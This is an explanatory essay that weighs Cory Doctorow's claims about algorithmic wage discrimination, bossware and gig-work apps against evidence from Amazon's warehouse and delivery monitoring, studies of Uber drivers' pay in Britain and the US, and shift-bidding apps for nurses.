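# Cory Doctorow on algorithmic wage discrimination, bossware and gig-work apps

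## Doctorow's argument, from warehouse monitoring to personalized pay

Algorithmic wage discrimination is the practice of paying workers different and changing amounts for similar work, using formulas that they cannot see and that draw on data about them. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term for what she observed among Uber and Lyft drivers in California. The practice is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, rate, discipline or pay workers. It appears most often on gig-work apps, which offer single rides, deliveries or shifts to people they usually treat as independent contractors. Employers with ordinary payrolls use some of the same tools, particularly bossware, the software and devices that monitor people while they work.

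Cory Doctorow took up Dubal's term in 2023 and made it part of a broader account of how technology firms treat the people who depend on them. Lawfare's *Cory Doctorow* page describes him as a science fiction author, activist and journalist who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He also coined "enshittification" for the way platforms attract users and business customers with good terms, then withdraw those terms to benefit shareholders. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* came out in June 2026.

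### Dubal's definition

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023), published in the Columbia Law Review, defines the practice as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, with those wages calculated by "ever-changing formulas using granular data" on location, individual behavior, demand, supply and other factors. The definition covers how a firm assigns jobs as well as what it pays for each one, because a driver who waits forty minutes for a well-paid ride may still earn very little per hour.

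Under algorithmic wage discrimination, two people who do the same work at the same moment can be paid at different rates, and neither can find out why. Variable pay is much older than software, but it doesn't always work this way. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1909), which Dubal discusses at length, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made mining companies pay by the weight of coal before it was sifted through a screen. Two miners could take home different sums, but each knew the rate per ton, and the law protected them from dishonest weighing. A commission or a bonus with published terms works in the same way. Surge pay, in its simplest form, raises the rate for every driver in a district when passengers outnumber cars. That rate changes with the hour and the place, but it is the same for everyone there.

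Dubal traces the method to price discrimination in consumer markets, where a seller charges each buyer as much as that buyer seems willing to pay. Applied to wages, she writes, it would "perhaps" let a firm pay each worker as little as that worker seems willing to take.

Dubal also contrasts the practice with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century system in which managers timed each motion of a factory worker to get more product out of every paid hour. Frederick Taylor at least maintained that his methods let both managers and workers know the rules of work. Dubal argues that app companies do not pay for waiting time, so they have little reason to keep workers busy every hour. They gain from a large pool of idle workers and from rules that nobody outside the firm can read.

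Her article distinguishes two kinds of wages. The first, which she finds mostly among employees, depends on productivity alone, as with a bonus tied to a delivery score. The second, which she finds mostly among contractors, combines productivity with supply, demand and personal data to lower labor costs, as with an offer based on what a particular driver will accept. The second kind requires the software to do much more.

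### The argument of April 2023

On April 12, 2023, Doctorow published *Gig apps trap reverse centaurs in wage-stealing Skinner boxes* on Pluralistic, his daily blog. The essay is polemical and jumps around, but its argument has four connected parts.

Doctorow's argument begins with how easily digital businesses can change their prices. To change the price of eggs in a physical shop, a grocer has to send someone round with a pricing gun, but in an online shop he can do it from a desk, as often as he likes. Doctorow calls this rapid, hidden adjustment of prices, conditions and offers "twiddling". When the platform is also a boss, it can adjust pay and the rules for earning it, and Doctorow says that these change faster than workers can learn them.

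Twiddling with wages would run into labor law if the workers were employees. Doctorow argues that gig companies avoid this through misclassification, which means treating people who are legally employees as independent contractors and denying them an employee's protections. A company that owes no hourly minimum can keep drivers on call without paying them. Contractor status also encourages variable pay, according to Dubal, because control over how people work is the main legal sign of employment. A firm that wants to avoid being an employer cannot simply order drivers to a place at a given time, but it can change what they stand to earn there.

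Doctorow argues that the firm then uses what it learns from monitoring to decide how much to offer. He describes an algorithm that combines files on individual drivers with data on all drivers to look for the smallest sum that will keep a given person from logging off. Drivers call those who take every job "ants" and those who hold out for good ones "pickers." Doctorow says the system gives pickers the best jobs to turn them into ants, and pays less to people who have already shown that they need the work. He compares the well-paid few to a fairground visitor who carries a giant teddy bear around all day and so persuades others to play a rigged game.

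Workers could defend themselves with software, such as an app that shows drivers the full pay for a delivery before they accept it. Doctorow calls this countertwiddling, and he finally argues that overlapping copyright, contract, patent and cybersecurity laws let the platforms suppress it.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Nobody disputes that software makes prices easy to change. Dubal herself qualifies the point about contractor status, noting that US employment law allows variable pay if it stays above the minimum wage and does not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. Employee status would therefore put a floor under twiddled wages but would not end them. The claim about the purpose of monitoring has the weakest support. Dubal writes that firms may "perhaps" pay the least a worker will accept. Doctorow writes that the algorithm tries to predict that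 sum, and by 2026 he says flatly that Uber calculates it from drivers' "inferred economic desperation." Uber denies that it tailors fares to individual drivers, and Dubal's interviews with drivers are only part of the evidence on whether it does.

### Reverse centaurs and chickenized workers

Much of Doctorow's writing on work relies on two metaphors. A centaur, a term he borrows from automation research, is a person assisted by a machine, such as a chess master who plays with the help of a chess program. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), he applied the phrase to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that farms out small online tasks to low-paid pieceworkers, and to warehouses where robots bring the shelves to the worker. The technology may be identical for centaurs and reverse centaurs, but Doctorow distinguishes them by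 who sets the pace and who can switch the machine off.

The term "chickenization" comes from American poultry farming. As Doctorow tells it in *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (2022), three processing companies have divided the country into territories, so each farmer has only one possible buyer. The processor dictates the breed, the feed, the design of the coop and the hours of light. It reveals the price only when the birds arrive, and pays just enough for the farmer to service the debt on the buildings and start again. The farmer is nominally independent and carries the risk.

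A chickenized reverse centaur takes orders from a machine, lacks the protections of an employee and pays for the equipment. A gig driver with a car loan fits this description well. Amazon's delivery network fits it less well, because the owners of the small delivery firms take on the vans and leases, while their drivers take orders from the machine. Doctorow made this distinction in 2022, when he called the owners chickenized and the drivers "more like the chickens."

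### What Amazon's scanners record

Doctorow says that reverse centaurs first appeared in warehouses and other company-owned sites, and that gig work later brought them into cars and homes. Amazon is his standard example, and an official French record covers its warehouses.

Warehouse workers at Amazon France Logistique carry scanners, which log each item as it moves through storage and dispatch. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the French case, Amazon declared that it monitored 43 quality indicators through these devices. Supervisors could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the past hour, the working time and any interruptions. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to three indicators in particular, which the EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, a summary by the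 European Data Protection Board, sets out:

- an error signal named "Stow Machine Gun," for an item that the worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the one before;
- an "idle time" signal, for a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more;
- a "latency" signal, for interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that such a business needs some monitoring but judged the extent of Amazon's disproportionate. According to trans.info's *Amazon France fined €32m for monitoring workers*, it also objected that Amazon kept all the data and resulting statistics for every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. The CNIL fined the company €32 million in a decision that became public in January 2024. Amazon replied that it measured idle time to find faults in the supply chain and did not want to control workers' every movement. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon nevertheless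 promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the threshold for idle warnings from ten minutes to thirty.

On December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut Amazon's fine from €32 million to €15 million and overturned key findings on the monitoring of warehouse staff. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found certain real-time productivity tools lawful under European privacy law. The case is still good evidence of what the scanners recorded, but it is much weaker evidence that recording it was illegal.

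In his 2021 post, Doctorow quotes the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor, who reported that a worker picks about 100 items an hour when walking the aisles and more than 300 in an automated system. Some of that gain comes from workers no longer having to walk, but they still stand, bend and reach at a speed the robots set. Doctorow says that injury rates at Amazon have risen every year in proportion to automation, and he links to an investigation by the news organization Reveal.

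US Senator Bernie Sanders was similarly harsh about Amazon's safety record in an inquiry that drew on a company paper called Project Soteria. Amazon rejects the inquiry's conclusions and says the paper is inaccurate and was never used. It also points out that a judge in Washington state examined the paper before ruling on claims about the company's pace of work. Amazon cites its 2023 rate of recordable injuries in courier and express delivery, which was 6.3, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

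That comparison favors Amazon, but it covers delivery, while the dispute over scanners and robots is about warehouses. Separate firms employ the van drivers, so a rate for Amazon's own staff may not include their injuries. A company can also have a below-average injury rate and still injure more people when it speeds up the work. Testing Doctorow's claim would require comparing similar sites that run at different speeds.

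### The buzzing wristbands

One of Doctorow's most vivid examples is wrong as stated. In the 2023 essay, he asks readers to think of Amazon warehouse workers who wear wristbands that buzz continuously to tell them where to put their hands. The sentence, which also covers the tracking of drivers' eyes, links to his February 2021 post, which does not mention wristbands.

The device comes from two patents that Amazon received in early 2018. In the design GeekWire described, a band emits ultrasonic pulses or radio signals, sensors near the storage bins locate the worker's hand, and the band can vibrate to show that the hand is heading for the right bin. Amazon said that the idea, "if implemented in the future," would free workers from handheld scanners, and GeekWire added that it was unclear if or when the company would build it. An essay in The New York Review of Books also mentions only a patent,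 not a working product. In 2020 Amazon did try out a different wearable, which was meant to enforce social distancing rather than guide hands. The BBC's *Amazon faces backlash over Covid-19 safety measures* described a plastic sleeve that beeped and lit up when workers came too close to one another, and reported that the company planned to test it first in one warehouse in Washington state.

Amazon patented the wristband, but there is no sign that it ever had workers wear it. The error has a limited effect on Doctorow's broader point, since the scanners already let supervisors see when each scan happens. But it is a reason for some caution about examples where he gives no better source than himself.

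### Cameras and scores in delivery vans

On paper, most of the people who drive Amazon's vans work for Delivery Service Partners, small firms that Amazon helps set up and that depend on it for business. Dubal examined the scorecards Amazon uses to rate these firms and their drivers. The scorecards have four categories (safety and compliance, reliability, quality, and team), and algorithms determine the scores in ways that change constantly. Amazon pays each firm a variable hourly rate plus bonuses that depend on the scores, and the firm relies heavily on those bonuses to cover repairs and wages. The firm may not refuse the cameras, and Amazon can also use the data to charge it fees, end its contract or have a particular driver removed.

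The cameras make mistakes that cost money. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes a system in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which made them lose a bonus. The Blueprint did not name the company, but Dubal identifies it as Amazon. The stated purpose of the cameras is safety, but one critic told the journalist Lauren Kaori Gurley that Amazon was really using them to avoid paying. Doctorow attributes this remark to a driver. According to Dubal's footnote, the speaker owned a delivery firm in Washington, which changes the meaning somewhat, because the firm had lost the money.

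In *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs*, from October 2025, Doctorow describes the drivers' experience in more detail, using *Driven Down*, a report by Adrienne Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas of the DAIR Institute. The report draws on interviews with drivers and Williams's own time in the job. Drivers use at least nine apps that monitor, score and discipline them. Many install these on their own phones, because the phones the firm provides are often broken and they face a penalty if an app is missing. The software marks drivers down both for braking suddenly and for falling behind on a route of several hundred stops. One man's score in an app called Mentor fell from 850 to 650 after he swerved to avoid an oncoming truck whose driver had fallen asleep. In another van, a faulty sensor reported an unfastened seatbelt more than 80 times in one shift.

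A driver with a low score can lose hours or be dismissed. Doctorow writes that the firm's income can also drop, from $0.50 per parcel to $0.10 or even to nothing. Dubal instead describes an hourly rate with bonuses, though on both accounts the firm earns less when its drivers' scores fall. Interviews like those in *Driven Down* are a good way to learn how a system can go wrong and what it is like to work under it, but they cannot measure how often a sensor fails or what share of drivers lose shifts over a score.

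### Monitoring for pace and monitoring for pay

Doctorow moves quickly from warehouses to vans to Uber, as if they were successive stages of one process. The technologies are related, but companies use the data for different purposes, so evidence of one use doesn't establish another.

In the French warehouses, Amazon used scanner data to manage stock, plan work and appraise employees, which affected the pace of work. The regulator's findings don't indicate that scans changed a worker's hourly wage, or that Amazon used them to estimate how little the worker would accept. The delivery vans are an intermediate case because scores there do affect money, most directly what Amazon pays the delivery firm. The driver, who typically earns an hourly wage, can lose shifts, a bonus or the job. Dubal counts this pay for measured performance as algorithmic wage discrimination because it can be opaque and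 badly measured, but it doesn't require guessing how desperate a worker is.

Payroll employees elsewhere have faced similar systems. Dubal cites a dispute at IBM Japan, which in 2019 introduced a "compensation advisor" based on its Watson software and refused to tell the union what data the system used. The union complained to the Tokyo labor commission that its members had received an average performance rating of 63.6 percent for their summer bonus, compared with 100 percent for employees overall.

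The Amazon material does not establish the separate claim that a company sets each person's pay at the lowest level they will accept. That claim needs evidence from the apps that price individual jobs.

### What Doctorow thinks AI is for

Doctorow also uses his theory of wages to explain why businesses want artificial intelligence. In the April 2023 essay, he interpreted a forecast by bankers of a $13 trillion AI market to mean that digital tools will speed up twiddling and other ways of holding down wages, and so transfer that sum from workers and consumers to shareholders.

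By December 2025 he had another explanation for the same figure. In a speech that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Doctorow attributes the "$13T growth story" to Morgan Stanley and says it depends on bosses replacing workers with AI, keeping half of each salary and giving the other half to an AI company. In both explanations the money comes out of wages, but if AI mainly lowers pay, people keep their jobs and earn less, whereas if it replaces workers, the jobs disappear. He connects the two in *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy* (2026), where he argues that mass dismissals leave the remaining staff afraid to complain about their pay, since plenty of others need the job. This mechanism is coherent, but Doctorow does not estimate how much of the $13 trillion would come from wages and how much from producing more.

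Doctorow (2026) returns to pay and prices in his latest statement, *Uber's labor crash*, published on November 12. He writes that businesses can program chatbots to sort customers and employees using surveillance data, and then to run automated experiments that find the highest prices and lowest wages those people will accept. He says AI has turned out to be "extremely good" at this. Using personal data to set a price for each buyer is called surveillance pricing. As evidence for his claim, he links to one of his earlier posts and cites Uber's profits, which he attributes to paying drivers less and charging riders more. Rising profits are consistent with that explanation, but they do not show that pricing each person separately produced them.

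Doctorow also wrote in the 2023 essay that such systems analyze the past to predict the future and fail when conditions change quickly, a caveat that fits awkwardly with the new confidence. His example was the period after the first waves of Covid-19, when millions of Americans left their jobs. Companies had been using scheduling software to keep employees below the hours that would entitle them to benefits, and the sudden labor shortage caught the companies unprepared.

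The 2026 essay also responded to a shortage. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had told investors that the supply of drivers was not keeping up with demand, and Doctorow argues that inflation and low pay had finally driven people away. If so, Uber's estimate of the pay drivers would accept was too low, or had become too low as their costs rose. Continuous experiments might correct such an error sooner than a model trained on old records, because every refused offer provides new data, but correcting it would mean paying drivers more.

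## Uber drivers' pay: interviews, tests and company records

Uber denies that it tailors pay to individual drivers. In December 2021 its data protection team told Worker Info Exchange, a British organization that helps gig workers obtain their data, that talk of pricing based on user profiles was "completely unfounded and factually incorrect." Dubal, who quotes the letter, says outsiders cannot judge whether it is accurate.

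Doctorow says that drivers' pay is low, that it varies unpredictably, and that Uber sets it according to how desperate each driver is. The letter contradicts only the last claim. Evidence of low or erratic pay does not refute that denial, because a company could pay badly and erratically without knowing anything about its workers.

The letter also predates the pay systems now in dispute. At the time, Uber paid its American drivers by a rate card, with fixed rates per mile and per minute. In 2022 it began replacing the card in much of the country with "upfront" offers, which it calculates for each trip using an undisclosed formula. It introduced a similar system, called dynamic pricing, in Britain in 2023.

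### What drivers told Dubal

Dubal began her fieldwork in 2014, after the first protest outside Uber's headquarters, and continued it for more than eight years. She spent thousands of hours at drivers' meetings and protests, in group chats and in private conversations, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. The drivers she studied belonged to groups that were organizing, and at their request she also spoke at town halls and legislative hearings. Spending so long with drivers gave her detail that no survey could, but drivers who join a campaign probably have more complaints than those who don't.

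In his 2023 essay on Pluralistic, Doctorow retells several of Dubal's interviews. One is with Adil, a Syrian refugee with a wife and five children, who borrowed money for a car after friends showed him screenshots of their earnings. He drove two hours to San Francisco, worked three days in a row and slept in the car. Doctorow writes that the algorithm "noticed that Adil needed the work, so it paid him less." In Dubal's account, Adil says that his friends earn more and that he cannot work out why, but neither he nor Dubal says that Uber cut his pay because he needed the money. The interview dates from March 2016, when base fares in California still depended on time and distance. Uber could have favored other drivers through bonuses or better jobs, but it was not yet calculating a separate base fare for every offer.

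Drivers' earnings can differ without any targeting. Dubal discusses a study of more than a million drivers, co-written by Uber's chief economist, Jonathan Hall. It found that women earned about 7 percent less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch software used gender. Hall and his colleagues attributed the gap partly to men's longer experience with the app and their faster driving. Dubal replies that Uber's pay structure turns such differences into unequal earnings. That is a fair criticism of the structure, but it is different from Doctorow's.

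Doctorow also gives the example of Melissa, who was trying to earn a $100 bonus for completing a set number of rides and found that jobs arrived more slowly as she got close. A driver named Domingo told Dubal a similar story. He had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed, then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He said he had no way to verify his suspicion. The complaint came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022, so it is common. But drivers will remember a long wait better when they are one ride short of $100 than when they are forty rides short. Uber could settle the question by comparing waits for drivers near a bonus with waits for other drivers at the same place and hour.

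The "fake surges" are even weaker evidence. One driver, Derrick, says the surge at the airport disappears once the parking lot fills up. A genuine surge would also end then, since higher pay is supposed to attract drivers until there are enough.

Drivers have stronger evidence when they compare the offers on their screens. Uber offers bonuses called quests, such as $50 to $200 for a hundred rides in a week. According to Nicole Moore, a leader of Rideshare Drivers United, some drivers get no quest in a given week and others get different amounts for the same target. So Uber does make different offers to different drivers, but the interviews don't establish how it chooses them. Random trials would also produce differences.

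### The two brothers

Sergio Avedian, who writes for the drivers' website The Rideshare Guy, compared the trip offers Uber sent to two brothers sitting side by side. One drove his Tesla for Uber occasionally, while the other rented a hybrid and drove often. According to Doctorow, the occasional driver got a higher offer for every trip, because Uber wants to turn occasional drivers into regular ones.

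Putting the phones side by side removes most differences of time and place, which interviews cannot do. But the brothers had different cars and worked different hours, and two people are too few to separate the effects. Uber charges passengers more for some categories of car, and the brothers may also have had different ratings or records of refusing jobs. A better test would use many pairs of drivers with the same kind of car and vary one thing at a time. Dubal mentions later videos in which drivers sitting together received different base pay for the same ride. These videos are strong evidence that drivers don't all get the same offer, but they don't show why.

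### Trip records from Britain

Larger samples became available when drivers started to pool their data. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange to analyze more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to request personal data from Uber, so the records came from the company's systems rather than from memory or screenshots.

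From 2020 to 2024 the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's preferred definition, which leaves out time spent waiting for a job, and £15.98 with waiting included. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs. After adjustment for inflation, pay including waiting fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Among the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before.

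Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company maintains, but the median share rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It took its largest shares from the most expensive fares, which helps explain how its revenue after drivers' pay rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour of driving while its average share stayed the same.

To measure how predictable pay was, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored it with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022. Dynamic pricing arrived in 2023, and a model trained on 2022 trips scored minus 54 on that year, so what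 experienced drivers had learned about good jobs was suddenly of little use.

A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so pay under the new system did follow a pattern, but a single driver would struggle to find it without data from thousands of other people's trips. If details of the trip predict most of the variation in pay, Uber cannot be setting pay mainly by who is driving. It could still pay particular drivers 5 percent less, because a difference that small would barely affect the score when pay varies so much between short and long trips.

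The 258 drivers were volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and people who request their data may already have had trouble with the company. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as an influx of new drivers. Their study is good evidence that these drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, but they did not test whether Uber based each driver's pay on what that driver would accept.

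### The American comparison

Kala (2026) did try to test that in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, using data that 647 drivers in 46 states had shared with the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group. The data cover 1.9 million trips between January 2021 and June 2025. Uber switched six of the states to upfront offers in March 2022 and 25 more that September, but kept the rate card in the other 15. This allowed Kala to use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pay where Uber switched with the change over the same period where it did not. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all the states equally, such as national inflation.

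Kala's main estimate is that the switch cut base pay by $1 a trip, or 6.3 percent. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its other estimates range from $0.69 to $2.41. One of the simpler calculations gives $0.76, with a margin of error that includes no loss.

The more important result is that drivers who turned down fewer offers lost more from the switch. Kala uses the share of offers a driver turns down as a sign of the lowest pay that driver will accept. Each 10-percentage-point decrease in that share went with an additional loss of about 11 cents a trip, or $14 a month for a typical driver. Pay also became more spread out among drivers in the states that switched, even for comparable trips.

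Kala explains these results with a model in which Uber makes a driver two offers in succession and learns from the response to the first. Suppose a passenger pays $25, and some drivers would accept $10 for the trip while others hold out for $15. If Uber offers everyone $15, it keeps $10 each time. If it offers $10, it keeps $15, but only when the driver says yes. The low offer is more profitable when the share of drivers who would accept $10 is greater than

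(25 − 15) / (25 − 10) = 2/3.

The same threshold applies over two rounds of offers. Above it, Uber gains by using the first offer to learn how choosy each driver is, then paying drivers the least they will accept in the second. Drivers who expect this can refuse a decent first offer to look choosier than they are. The model closely matches Doctorow's account of "ants" and "pickers" and shows that the strategy would make money, though it cannot show that Uber uses it.

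Kala's own description of the policy suggests another explanation for the rejection result. Drivers could not see the fare before accepting a trip under the rate card, but they could with upfront offers. Choosy drivers could then start turning down badly paid trips, which would raise their average pay relative to drivers who took everything and widen the spread between drivers, even if Uber drew everyone's offers from the same pool. Kala has no data on the offers that drivers refused, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart. Kala also measured rejection rates only once, over each driver's latest three months, so the new pay system may have influenced the rates themselves. An attempt to correct for this left the effect in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

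The British study seems to point the other way. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept more offers, though Binns and colleagues describe the difference as small. The two findings are partly compatible, because Kala measured pay per trip and the British study measured pay per hour. A driver who takes every job may earn less on each one but spend less time waiting for the next. The studies do disagree on other points. Kala found that waits between trips became about 1.6 minutes shorter after the switch and that passengers paid $2.88 less, while in Britain waits grew longer and fares went up.

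### What Uber says and what its records contain

The strongest evidence against a broad reading of Uber's denial is what its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024. In a call quoted by Binns and colleagues, he said that Uber had moved from flat rates for time and distance to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver." He also described matching trips to drivers based on the drivers' preferences and "behavioral patterns," and called this the company's focus for the future.

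Khosrowshahi's remarks are very hard to reconcile with the 2021 letter, if the letter is still meant to describe what Uber does. But he did not say that Uber looks for the lowest pay a driver will tolerate. A driver may prefer airport runs, for example, or trips that end near home. His remarks support the claim that Uber uses drivers' past behavior to decide what to offer them, but do not show whether it uses that behavior to pay them less.

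Uber's internal data could answer the question, and a few outsiders have seen some of it. David Weil, a former head of labor standards at the US Department of Labor, was the lead expert witness for the Massachusetts attorney general in a case over whether Uber and Lyft drivers were employees. The companies settled in 2024. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*, Weil (2026) says he had access to evidence the state had gathered over several years. He discloses only what he said publicly in his testimony, so readers get his expert account of the business without the records behind it.

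Doctorow wrote about the article at length in July 2026, in Pluralistic's *Workplace "flexibility" isn't*. Most of what he takes from Weil is about risk. Uber controls its advertising, its prices and the number of drivers on the road, but drivers bear the cost when there are too few passengers. Doctorow adds that a driver who accepts low offers may see them fall permanently, because the app treats acceptance as a sign of desperation. He links to his own 2023 essay for this claim, not to Weil's testimony.

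### Flexibility

Uber's main defense of its model is that drivers like it. Tony West, its chief legal officer, wrote after the Massachusetts settlement that people should be able to choose work that fits around their lives. Weil accepts that people like to control when and where they work but, as Doctorow reports, argues that Uber could offer the same freedom and also give drivers employee protections, at a higher cost to itself. Dubal gives the example of a delivery platform called Bring Your Package. When it hired its contractors as employees, researchers found no loss of the flexibility that workers wanted.

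What happens on a small platform may not happen at Uber, though. Doctorow writes that a company which owed drivers an hourly minimum would turn some of them away when it had enough cars on the road, and he counts this as a benefit because they would no longer burn fuel for nothing. He seems not to notice that drivers who value being able to log on at any moment would lose some of that freedom. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much money drivers lose by waiting, and so on their hourly pay.

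### From C$21.12 to C$2.50

Doctorow's favorite example comes from Toronto, where Uber proposed to guarantee drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage. In *What's a "gig work minimum wage"* (Pluralistic, February 2026), he puts the guarantee at C$21.12 an hour and the real wage at about C$2.50. The guarantee covers only engaged time, the time a driver spends on an accepted job.

He had used the lower figure two years earlier in Pluralistic's *Lies, damned lies, and Uber* (2024). It came from *Legislated Poverty*, a report by the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario (RDAO, 2024) and the campaign coalition RideFairTO. Ontario's minimum wage was then C$16.55, so the guarantee came to C$19.86. City staff had estimated that drivers spent about 60 percent of their time on the way to a passenger or carrying one. RDAO calculated costs at the Canadian tax agency's rate of C$0.62 per kilometer, which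 comes to C$9.41 an hour in heavy traffic and C$13.64 when cars move faster and cover more distance. Doctorow's C$21.12 corresponds to a later minimum wage of C$17.60, but he kept the old result. The right-hand column below uses C$21.12 with the same assumptions about time and costs.

| | 2024 promise | 2026 promise |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rate per engaged hour | C$19.86 | C$21.12 |
| Rate per hour worked, at 60 percent engaged | C$11.92 | C$12.67 |
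| Left after costs of C$9.41 an hour | C$2.51 | C$3.26 |
| Left after costs of C$13.64 an hour | −C$1.72 | −C$0.97 |

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how little such a guarantee protects drivers. But the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. The tax agency's rate includes depreciation, insurance and loan interest, and a driver who would own the car anyway might reasonably count less.

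More seriously, Doctorow treats C$2.50 as what drivers earn, when it is at best the hourly minimum that Uber's proposal would leave a typical driver after costs. For actual median pay, RDAO started from Uber's own figure of C$33.35 per engaged hour and arrived at C$6.37 to C$10.60 after waiting time and costs. Slee (2023), in *High Emissions and Low Pay*, estimated less than C$8 for full-time drivers. Both estimates are far below the minimum wage, so Doctorow had no need to exaggerate. In the July essay on Pluralistic, he applied the C$2.50 figure to drivers in general without mentioning Toronto, and by November 2026 he was writing that Uber pay in Toronto "nets out to something like $2.50/hour."

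### The 2023 wage figures and Proposition 22

Three American figures in the 2023 essay have the same problem. Doctorow writes that Uber-funded economists at Cornell claimed drivers earned $23 an hour, that better data showed the true average was $9.74, and that pay then "fell to $6.22" in California after Proposition 22. The ballot measure, passed in 2020, lets app companies treat drivers as contractors and guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage for engaged time only.

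The first two numbers are for Seattle, not the whole country. RDAO's summary gives $23.30 for the study that Uber funded, $9.63 for one that the city commissioned and $9.67 for a reanalysis by a data firm, which objected that the Uber-funded study had left out or underestimated several expenses. The California number, which Dubal gives as $6.20, is based on 55 drivers over six weeks in late 2021. Rideshare Drivers United helped recruit them. The number subtracts the value of lost benefits as well as expenses. Comparing a Seattle estimate with the California one cannot show that pay fell after the measure passed.

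Estimates of pay before costs are much higher. Drivers in Kala's sample earned about $30 an hour, counting waits of up to an hour. So vehicle costs account for much of the difference between a decent wage and a very low one.

Doctorow also wrote in an April 2023 essay that the courts had struck down Proposition 22 because of a drafting error. A trial judge ruled against it in August 2021, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. But a state appeals court had already reversed most of that decision in March 2023, and the state Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. A driver in California can still spend a whole shift waiting and have no legal claim to pay for it.

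### The invented "desperation score"

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user seemed to provide the missing proof. The user claimed to be a developer at a large food-delivery company and wrote that its software gave each courier a hidden "desperation score." Couriers who quickly accepted very low offers supposedly got a high score, and the app then stopped showing them better-paid orders. The post reached millions of people.

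Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the user for evidence and received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and a long technical document. The photograph turned out to be AI-generated, and Newton concluded that the story was a hoax. It was easy to believe because it closely resembled what Doctorow and others had described since 2023, and anyone who had followed that debate could have written it. The British trip records are less dramatic, but Uber itself supplied them to named drivers who had a legal right to request them.

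## Gig nurses and the claim that debt sets their pay

Doctorow's best-known example of pay based on desperation comes from nursing. He says the apps hospitals use to hire nurses by the shift buy data on each nurse's credit-card debt, then offer the lowest wages to those who owe the most. By his account, Uber infers a driver's need for money from the jobs the driver accepts, while the nursing apps would learn of a nurse's need directly from debt data.

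Doctorow relies on *Uber for Nursing*, a brief by Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda that the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published in December 2024. Wells and Spilda interviewed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants between November 2023 and September 2024. All had worked through at least one of four apps: CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed.

### How the apps fill a shift

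A worker who joins one of these apps uploads a license, vaccination records and the results of drug and tuberculosis tests, and agrees to a background check. Nobody interviews her. She can then ask for shifts of six, eight or twelve hours at hospitals, nursing homes and other short-staffed facilities. Software usually decides who gets each shift, notifies the facility, clocks the worker in and out, and sends her pay.

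In April 2026 Wells, Spilda and the employment-law specialist Maya Pinto published a follow-up, the AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing*. They found gig nursing platforms in every US state. ShiftKey says it works with 10,000 organizations, and the Department of Veterans Affairs in Kentucky pays the company about $1 million a year under a contract.

Some shifts have a posted rate that workers can accept or decline. On ShiftKey and Clipboard Health, workers can also bid against one another, and the lowest bid wins. The AI Now Institute describes the experience of Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia. Her recommended bid on ShiftKey is sometimes $23.25 an hour and sometimes $25.58. If she bids too high, the app labels her bid "Fair." If she bids too many times, she has to accept the facility's default rate. She doesn't know what data ShiftKey uses to set her pay, or why other workers get more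 than she does for certain shifts.

In an interview with Bansal in *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, Wells said that many apps would block an absurdly low bid, such as $3 an hour, but that she couldn't tell whether the facility or the app company chose the minimum.

One of the brief's main findings is that two nurses can earn different amounts for the same hours in the same hospital. Bidding can produce that difference even without personal data, because nurses make different bids.

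Hospitals can also vary their rates by need. CareRev sells "Smart Rates," software that recommends hourly pay from "market demand and past performance." A clinical director at Mercy, a group of 51 hospitals that uses a gig nursing platform, said it offers the most money where and when the need is greatest, which sounds much like surge pay. An administrator elsewhere said that without such a tool, the hospital would probably have raised pay for everyone who picked up a shift. So variable rates can hold down a hospital's wage bill even if the software has no data on an individual nurse's finances.

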